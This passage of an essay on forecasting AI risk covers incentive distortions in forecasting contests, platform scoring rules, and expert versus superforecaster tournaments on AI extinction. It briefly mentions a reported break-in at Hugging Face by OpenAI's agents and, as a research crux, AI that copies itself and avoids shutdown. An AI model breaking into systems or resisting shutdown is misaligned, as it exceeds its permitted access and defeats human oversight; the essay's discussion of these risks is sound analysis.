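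When everyone reasons this way, 0.71 isn't enough, because somebody else will say 0.72. The reports climb until all ten people say 1.0, and then one person who switches to 0 would win 30% of the time. The reports stop changing when seven people say 1.0 and three say 0. Each person then has a 10% chance of winning, the same as if everyone had been honest, and switching sides would lower it. Nobody believes the number they reported, but the average is still exactly 0.7, so an observer should trust the average rather than the winner's report.

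Some contestants do choose their entries strategically. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. He built one model of the games and another of what rivals would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

#### Why more questions help

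If the ten people agreed about everything, a longer contest wouldn't discourage gambling. One of them could copy the others on 99 questions, change the hundredth forecast slightly, and still win 70% of the time. Long contests discourage gambling because real forecasters disagree, so their scores spread out and a small change to one forecast seldom decides the winner.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest in which a forecaster who knew the true odds faced 30 others over five questions. When this forecaster reported those odds honestly, they finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random draw. Distorting one forecast raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Once a contest had about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less. Separating consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes far more questions, about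 100 according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

These figures are too optimistic for contests about AI, because the questions are related. Twenty questions about AI in 2027 may all depend on whether progress speeds up, so someone who bets on fast progress throughout will finish near the top or near the bottom. The winner of a single such contest may just have made the right bet.

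### Standing out and fitting in

The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen worked out what happens when forecasters also have private evidence. Their 2006 paper, *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compares the motive of winning a contest with that of looking well informed.

Suppose the consensus is that some AI milestone will arrive in 2040, and a forecaster has private evidence that points to 2030. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 2035, halfway between them.

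In a contest with one prize and many entrants, most rivals will be somewhere near 2040. If the milestone arrives in 2040, the winner has to share the prize with a crowd, but if it arrives in 2032 there will be few people to share with. It therefore pays to move away from the consensus. If τ is the precision of the private evidence and ν that of the consensus, the honest weight on the private evidence is τ/(τ+ν), but contestants give it a weight of

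$$C = \frac{\sqrt{\tau^2 + 4\nu\tau} - \tau}{2\nu}$$

which is always larger. With equal precisions it is 0.62 instead of 0.5.

Now suppose there is no contest, only an audience judging the quality of the forecaster's sources. The audience takes the forecast at face value, infers the private evidence behind it, and later compares that evidence with what happens. It would infer from a forecast of 2035 that the evidence pointed to 2030. The forecaster would rather seem to have had evidence pointing to 2035, their own best guess of the truth, so they say 2037.5, which is what an honest person with that evidence would have said.

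| Motive | Weight on private evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 2035 |
| Winning a contest | 0.62 | 2033.8 |
| Looking well informed to a trusting audience | 0.25 | 2037.5 |

If the audience were wise enough to expect the shading and correct for it, the forecaster would have a reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that no precise report is then credible, and the forecaster can credibly say only something rough, such as "earlier than the consensus". For a careful reader this is worse than the exaggeration in a contest, because a reader who knows the contest's rules can work back from a report of 2033.8 to evidence pointing to 2030, but can't recover a number from a vague remark.

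Both motives usually operate at once. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines them in one model, in which forecasts are too cautious or too bold depending on which motive is stronger. Forecasters report honestly only if the two motives cancel out exactly.

#### Which model fits AI forecasting

The contest model fits prize tournaments and leaderboards. It also fits the looser competition for attention among people who publish detailed scenarios, because the one person who predicts the outcome correctly will be much more famous than fifty people who come close.

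The reputation model fits people whom an audience judges informally, such as a researcher asked for a timeline in an interview. Such people gain by moving their answer towards what their audience believes. In 2019 that would have meant later dates for an academic, but in a Berkeley office where everyone expects powerful AI soon, it means earlier ones. The model may also explain why so many people say that AI is coming "sooner than most people think" without giving a year. Famous forecasters may behave differently, because people move towards the consensus in this model only if they don't know how skilled they are. Those who do know have a reason to exaggerate how much they disagree with the consensus, since better evidence justifies moving further from it.

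Most of the data on these models come from finance. In the studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite, analysts' unusually high forecasts tended to be too high, as the contest model predicts. Too few forecasts about AI timelines can be checked against outcomes yet to run a similar test.

Neither model covers P(doom), because both assume that the audience eventually learns what happened. Someone giving a P(doom) is more like an employee whose boss can judge a report only by comparing it with the boss's own opinion. The employee therefore has a reason to guess that opinion and repeat it.

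### A lottery that restores honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes completely determine the winner, honest reporting can't always be strictly better than every alternative. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, but a contest has only a finite number of possible outcomes, so at least two different reports must win in exactly the same cases. A person who believes one of them has the same chance of winning if they submit the other.

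Their solution is to choose the winner by lottery and give better forecasters more tickets. With n contestants, contestant i wins with probability

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \bar{R}_{-i}\right)$$

where R_i is the contestant's score under a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score, and the last term is the average score of everyone else. A contestant can't affect the other people's scores, so the way to get the best chance of winning is to get the best expected score, which means being honest.

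In the example with ten people, honest reporting is again the best strategy, but only by a small margin. Reporting 0.71 now lowers the chance of winning from 10% to 9.999%, and reporting 1.0 lowers it to 9.1%.

The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. Somebody who knew for certain whether the event would happen, competing against nine people who say 0.7, would win only 12.1% of the time. On a single question, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, or one in 500 in a contest with a thousand entrants. Both the best forecaster and sponsors who want to find and hire that person will dislike this.

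Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest a longer version with a separate lottery for each question, where whoever wins the most lotteries takes the prize. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But the person who knew every answer would still need well over a thousand questions like this one to win nine times out of ten. The longer version keeps people honest only if they can't learn anything about one question from another, which is seldom true of questions about AI.

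### Questions that resolve too late

A question about whether AI will reach some level by 2040 can resolve "yes" on any day but can't resolve "no" until 2040. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster who noticed the same pattern in a question on antitrust lawsuits. A "yes" would earn a lot of points, while a "no" was years away, and by then the forecaster probably wouldn't care. People who think this way will report probabilities that are too high, so their AI timelines will be too early.

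Some scoring rules have rewarded people for reporting probabilities they didn't believe. Good Judgment Open, a public site that has been a source of new superforecasters, averaged each person's score over the days a question was open. If a question resolved early, the average covered only those few days. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. Sempere and Lawsen calculated that under the 2021 rules, a forecaster would score best by reporting 74% for the first two weeks. They doubt that this flaw explains the success of the original superforecasters, who beat rival teams by more than it could plausibly produce.

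Metaculus removes the error in the average by counting a score of zero for every day between an early resolution and the planned closing date. But this can't make people care about points they will receive in 2040.

#### Predicting other people's predictions

Another approach is to pay people now for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting good forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and find the best answer, they can best match its median by doing the same.

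In one experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on what actually happened, another competed on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group received prizes at random. On the main measure, the median person in each of the first two groups was equally accurate, and both groups beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, those predicting the panel's forecasts did slightly worse than those scored on real outcomes.

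This is encouraging, but the outcomes were only weeks away and the panel was known to be good at such questions. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about human extinction. The authors also describe several ways in which the method can fail:

- **Low effort.** If everyone expects everyone else to give a quick answer of zero, zero wins. At least some contestants must be known to take the work seriously.
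- **Shared bias.** Someone who thinks the other group is too gloomy should report the gloomy number.
- **Private evidence.** A contestant should ignore a fact that the other group won't know. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.
- **Collusion.** Friends in different groups can agree on their answers, so organisers should keep the membership secret.

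The danger of shared bias is greatest in a close-knit community. If AI safety researchers predict one another's P(doom), a good score shows that they know what their colleagues think, but they could score just as well if they were all wrong. The choice of panel therefore matters more than the scoring formula. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using the same method to judge questions and explanations as well as probabilities. A 2022 tournament on extinction risk used it for long-range forecasts.

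### The rules on the main platforms in 2026

Metaculus ranks people in tournaments by their peer scores, which measure how much better or worse each forecast did than everyone else's on the same question. It adds up each person's scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of the total. Anyone whose total is negative or whose share would be less than $50 gets nothing.

As a compromise, Metaculus divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that dividing it in proportion to the totals themselves would have given everyone a tiny prize, while the old system gave the best forecaster an average of 41% of the pool. When Metaculus applied the new formula to past tournaments, the winner's share fell to 21% and the top ten together received 73%.

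Squaring also gives people some reason to gamble, because a total of 150 earns nine times as much as a total of 50. Suppose everyone in a tournament believes an event has an 80% chance, and one contestant considers reporting 90%. This lowers the contestant's expected total by about 4 points but makes it more variable. If other contestants' claims on the prize pool stay about the same, the gamble raises the expected prize of someone who expects fewer than about 120 points from the other questions. The good forecaster in Sylvain's example earns 20 points a question and so should stop gambling after about six questions, while a mediocre one might have reason to continue throughout the tournament. Metaculus therefore calls its system "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions, and it gives closely related questions less weight.

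**Manifold** runs markets in a play currency called mana. Users buy "yes" or "no" shares, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability. A user who wants as much mana as possible should buy "yes" whenever that price is below their own estimate. But Manifold ranks users by profit, and Witkowski and colleagues point out that users trying to top a play-money leaderboard have the same incentive to gamble as entrants in a contest with one prize. The user who creates a market usually decides how it resolves, so it is worth checking who that was.

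Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. A "yes" share pays a dollar if the event happens, so someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to profit by buying at any price below 70 cents. Neither gives a prize for coming first, and people who are wrong lose their own money, so they have good reason to think carefully.

Real-money markets do worse on distant questions because they tie up traders' money. Suppose everyone believes an event has a 5% chance of happening within four years, and they could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A "no" share is then worth about 81 cents today and a "yes" share about 4 cents. The price of "yes" could be anywhere between 4 and 19 cents without giving any of them a reason to trade. Paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi has done, narrows this range. No payment can fix a market on human extinction because, as with a private bet, anyone who bet on extinction and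 won couldn't collect.

| | Metaculus tournaments | Manifold | Kalshi and Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Share of a prize pool | Play money and rank | Cash profit |
| Main reason to misreport | Squared totals, when there are few questions | Competition for rank | Profit from misleading other traders |
| Weakness on distant questions | Points arrive years later | Play money is tied up for years | Real money is tied up for years |

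#### Copying and secrecy

Contestants can often do well by copying the crowd. In 2021 Lawsen, then a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community's median on every question. Metaculus now hides the community forecast when many tournament questions first open, so early entrants have to make their own forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* ranks people only on forecasts made by January 17, which limits late copying but also means the ranking doesn't reward updating well during the year.

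Competition also discourages people from sharing evidence. Organisers of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with $50,000 in prizes, had to require at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less after realising it was better not to share. As a partial remedy, *The Metaculus Cup Series is live* announced a separate prize for the ten best comments, which can win for their reasoning even if they point to the wrong outcome.

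In markets, traders may also spread false information. In 2017 an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a survey showing the singer Kid Rock ahead in a Michigan Senate race. On the betting site PredictIt, shares in the sitting senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 the next day. The pollster may have meant the survey more as a joke than as a way to make money, but anyone who had bet on the fall could have profited. A rumour about an unreleased AI model would be at least as hard to check as that survey.

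### How the wording steers the debate

Even honest forecasters answer only the question as written. Gil argues in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that how an organiser defines a question can largely determine how much anyone learns from the answers.

One of the most quoted AI timelines is the median forecast on a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which people often treat as the date when AGI will arrive. The question requires a single system to pass a certain kind of Turing test, do well on a maths exam and a test of understanding pronouns, and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. A company could build a system that does most office work and never test it on the video game, so the forecast partly depends on whether forecasters expect anyone to run the tests. If the median moves by two years, people may have changed their minds about AI progress or only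 about how the question's criteria will be met.

Organisers want questions that a stranger could settle without argument, which favours benchmark scores, company revenues and release dates. Such questions are much harder to write about whether a model is deceiving its developers, or whether a safety rule worked. Debate can then drift towards what is easy to measure. The organisers of the ACX contest pay for good questions as well as good forecasts, with a top award of $700 this year.

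Answers to questions about policy are especially easy to misread. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking how many people will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. Forecasters might give a higher number for the first case even if they think masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require them when an outbreak is bad. Similarly, a forecaster might give a higher chance of an AI disaster in a world with strict AI laws, because a frightening accident might have led to those laws. An opponent of regulation could quote that forecast as evidence that the laws would be harmful. To learn what the forecaster thinks the laws would do, the organiser should ask what would happen if they took effect tomorrow, with everything else unchanged.

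## What tournaments between experts and generalist forecasters found

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran a contest on existential risk, a subject poorly suited to forecasting contests. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Over four months they answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100.

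### The 2022 tournament

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's forecasts before deciding whether to revise their own. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions about the distant future, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, paying people for predicting one another's answers.

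The AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers expected months of discussion, with money at stake, to bring the two groups closer together, because the experts knew the subject and the superforecasters knew how to forecast. After those discussions, the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

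The participants who worried most about AI also overestimated how much risk other people would report. This error cost them money under reciprocal scoring, so they probably weren't trying to exploit the scoring rule. People would make the same mistake if most of their acquaintances were as worried as they were.

### How the short-range forecasts did

By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

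| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad, the experts gave the true outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A reader who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress could now reasonably favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives about 65 to 1, but that figure treats the results as unrelated. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The experts did not expect the Olympiad result either, and gave it less than one chance in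 eleven.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but they were more accurate only in AI. People may go into a field partly because they expect it to advance quickly soon.

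Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters, despite their record in geopolitics, therefore had no visible advantage over people forecasting in their own field. Forecasting skill still mattered, because a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

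Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. For a short-range question about AI, the trend is probably a sensible starting point, and a forecaster who departs from it should be able to explain why.

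The questions were also easy for the algorithms, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that always predicts no change has been right about human extinction every year so far, but it would fail to predict an extinction if one were coming.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. The results therefore don't justify dismissing either the experts' 3%, since the superforecasters had no better record on these questions, or the superforecasters' 0.38%, even though they misjudged the Olympiad. The test was weak, however, because it used only 38 questions, many of them about subjects other than AI, and could have missed a modest relationship. A reader with no reason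 to prefer either group might average the two figures and get about 1.7%, or take the geometric mean and get 1.1%.

More of the questions resolve in 2030. In one of them, the experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't long enough to absorb them. By the time he wrote this, the institute had run a smaller study that gave people more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. A version of the paper appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

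The organisers recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start of the debate, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, these forecasts were 20% and 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group moved. The concerned group's median odds fell from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times. These changes overstate the debate's effect, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that politicians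 and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Small changes of belief are common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, in which about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run a study together and look at the result, which nobody can yet do for questions about 2100.

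#### What they disagreed about

They didn't disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups parted over what would follow:

- how long it would take AI to get far beyond humans at everything that matters
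- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics already expected very capable systems this century but thought humans would stay in charge for centuries afterwards, so it is hard to say how they should react to fast progress in AI.

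The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. For a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the concerned group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. Some sceptics also objected to being called sceptics, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The headline question defined "existential catastrophe" narrowly, as extinction or a collapse of the population or the economy that lasted at least a million years. If AI took control and most people survived under it, the question would resolve "no". Someone who mainly feared losing control could therefore give a low probability and still be very worried.

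#### Why waiting until 2030 won't settle it

The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between the forecasts of a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

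That sounds feeble, but a simple calculation shows why most cruxes do no better. Suppose a concerned person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%, so they are 24 points apart. Both think there is a 20% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous ability. If they do, the concerned person will go up to 41% and the sceptic to 5%, a gap of 36 points. If they don't, the two will go down to 21% and 0%, a gap of 21. The expected gap is

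$$0.2 \times 36 + 0.8 \times 21 = 24$$

which is where they started. The same thing happens with any consistent numbers, provided that the two people agree on how likely the finding is and the concerned person remains the more worried one either way.

They can generally expect to converge only if they disagree about what will happen next. Suppose the concerned person thinks the finding is 60% likely, and would go to 35% with it and 10% without it, while the sceptic's numbers stay the same. An observer who thinks the finding is 40% likely can then expect the gap to fall from 24 points to 18. But in the 2023 study, different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement about 2100. Two people who expect the same events by 2030 but draw different conclusions from them can still disagree after those events happen.

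The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI harmfully seeking power. Neither side expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than any benchmark score, but it doesn't show that a system can keep itself running and resist shutdown.

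### The expert panel's forecasts and what happened

The institute's newest project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), surveys a larger group every month. The group includes 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the experts tended to expect more progress.

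AI progress has already outpaced several of the forecasts. Todd (2026) compares some of them with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the panel.

| Measure | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
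| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 (experts) | OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026 |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
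| Share of work assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, and only one had been solved when the panel made its forecast. A 60% chance by 2040 leaves little probability for the year after the forecast, though the event coming early doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong. AI researchers outside the panel did worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

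Todd concludes that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that adding up to a year to their six-month predictions would have worked well. This may be right about benchmarks and revenue. But he chose the comparisons himself, and faster AI progress than expected would by itself make most of the forecasts in the table wrong. The panel was also right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment so far. It is too early to judge the company leaders' boldest claim, that AI will match or exceed humans in general by 2026–2029.

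#### The panel changes its mind

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first survey, which asks panellists to rate the likely importance of AI by 2040. On the scale, 7 means a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by about half in nine months, without any organised debate between them.

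Three quarters of individuals stayed within a point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

Superforecasters now even expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The demanding definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' 2050 median also assumes that the panellists will agree by 2100. Allowing for the 20% chance that they won't moves the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance to about 2057.

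The survey also shows how quickly these forecasts go out of date. It opened on April 20 and included a forecast of the longest task AI would manage by December. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result for Anthropic's Mythos model that was already within the range of the groups' medians for December.

#### Forecasts of danger and benefit

In May and June the panel forecast the risk of a catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance that AI causes one and a 15% chance of one from any cause. These forecasts aren't comparable with the extinction forecasts of 2022,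 because killing a tenth of humanity is far easier than killing nearly everyone. The difference between 2% and 10% also can't be attributed to speed alone, since a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways.

Superforecasters weren't always less worried than the experts. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the experts gave 62% and the public 35%. So superforecasters' low estimates of extinction don't come from a general refusal to believe that AI could do serious harm.

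The same experts also expect large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which surveyed them in June and July 2026, the median expert puts American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The experts expect rich countries' economies to grow 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, more than double the recent rate. These forecasts make it harder to explain their 10% figure as mere pessimism about technology.

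The panel's widely quoted figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030 is the share of panellists that experts expected to choose "rapid" as the best description of progress by then. The institute first reported it as the chance of rapid progress, but the two can differ. Someone certain that exactly 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" might see no chance of a majority doing so. The institute changed the wording after a reader pointed this out.

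### Who was in each group

The organisers of the 2023 study picked people because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't show how common either view is. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other people in effective altruism suggested the concerned participants. All 11 of these participants were experts of some kind, but their 20% chance of catastrophe doesn't represent expert opinion as a whole. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave extinction a 3% chance, and two of the 11 sceptics in 2023 were also domain experts.

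Superforecasters were selected differently, most of them by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran, mainly on geopolitics. The status quo usually survives until a question closes, so these tournaments favour people who are slow to expect dramatic change. That habit helps in forecasting coups and elections, but it seems to have made forecasts of AI benchmarks less accurate. Nobody can say whether it helps or hurts in forecasting human extinction, because there is no record to learn from.

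Selection probably biases the experts in the other direction. A person who thinks AI will never be dangerous has little reason to become a specialist in its dangers, so the expert panel's mix is useful. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers among the experts who answered. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between these groups, which is stronger evidence than agreement among people in one Berkeley office. However, the panellists were all willing to spend about 44 minutes a month answering questions about AI, and that commitment will have put off people who find the subject silly.

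### Stubbornness, starting assumptions or poor incentives

There are three possible explanations for why the groups talked for so long and changed their views so little. Stubbornness, at least in its crude form, is the least convincing. The participants in 2023 put in many hours, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The superforecasters on the later panel also changed their views more than the experts did once AI had achieved more.

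The forecasters may still have updated too slowly, though that is a smaller fault than ignoring the evidence. Superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks between 2022 and 2025, and panellists underestimated it again in 2025 and 2026. If the direction of the second miss was predictable from the first, the forecasters weren't making full use of what they had seen.

Different starting assumptions between the two groups fit the findings better. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future.

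The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree if they start from the same prior probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that the result also requires them to know each other's current estimates and to know that everyone involved is rational. So a lasting disagreement doesn't show that anybody is being unreasonable, because the priors may differ, and sharing evidence doesn't remove that difference.

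New evidence can even make the disagreement look worse. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% should move to about 1%, and a concerned person who put it at 25% should move to about 77%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to 76, even though both have updated correctly. The sceptic would need three such findings in all, each independent of the others, to reach 50%.

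But calling a belief a prior doesn't explain where it came from, and people can use the label to avoid defending any belief. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI on a popular podcast, takes a more useful approach by sorting each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. In the 2023 study, both groups used the same definition of catastrophe and expected similar levels of AI ability by 2100. Several sceptics also thought that even their own low estimates justified concern. Most of the remaining disagreement was about causes, such as how an AI would come to have dangerous goals and what could stop it. Researchers can investigate some of these questions now.

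Poor incentives could also explain the lack of movement in forecasts. In 2022 participants could win money for improving other people's forecasts, but not for being persuaded themselves. Karger and colleagues had warned in their proposal for such tournaments that long-range debates tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh the competing claims. A participant who changed their forecast for 2100 would never learn whether the new one was better, and might have to explain the change to colleagues.

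In 2023, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of new evidence, but they couldn't rule out that people simply want to agree with their friends. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to vary the rewards, for instance by randomly choosing which participants' forecasts their colleagues will see. So far nobody has tried this with people debating AI risk.

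## How prizes, labels and rival accounts shape the argument over what is going wrong

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write the question that everyone answers. Public argument about AI has no organisers, so people also compete over what the question should be. People who fear losing control of AI ask whether engineers can make it obedient, while those who fear the AI companies ask who will own it and may find obedient AI even more worrying.

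### Diagnosis, remedy and call to action

Sociologists call this competition "framing". *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews the research on protest movements and divides framing into three tasks: diagnosing a problem and saying who is to blame, proposing a remedy, and giving people a reason to act. In AI safety, a movement might say that companies are building systems they can't control, propose an international pause, and call on people to march. Someone can accept the diagnosis and still think a pause would give the lead to a less careful country.

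Groups compete over the diagnosis because it limits which remedies seem reasonable. If the problem is a technical flaw, the money should go to engineers. If it is a race between companies, legislators matter more, and if it is concentrated wealth, the answer may be to break up the companies. People therefore have a reason to favour whichever diagnosis calls for their own skills.

People can agree that a danger exists and still disagree about its cause. In the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, peace groups fought bitterly over whether to blame the arms industry, capitalism, runaway technology, moral decline or one or both superpowers. Activists who stressed that the threat was severe and urgent came to doubt that they could do anything about it, and kept themselves going by appealing to duty. A campaigner who privately puts P(doom) at 95% may therefore have a reason to give a lower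 figure in public.

Framing theory is about why messages spread, which has little to do with whether they are true. Followers need only something they can point to as evidence, and it helps if the speaker's past makes them credible. Peace groups put former defence insiders such as Daniel Ellsberg on stage, much as AI campaigners now welcome people who have left AI companies. When Benford and Snow wrote, few researchers had studied messages that failed, so the theory is probably better at explaining past successes than at predicting new ones.

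### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

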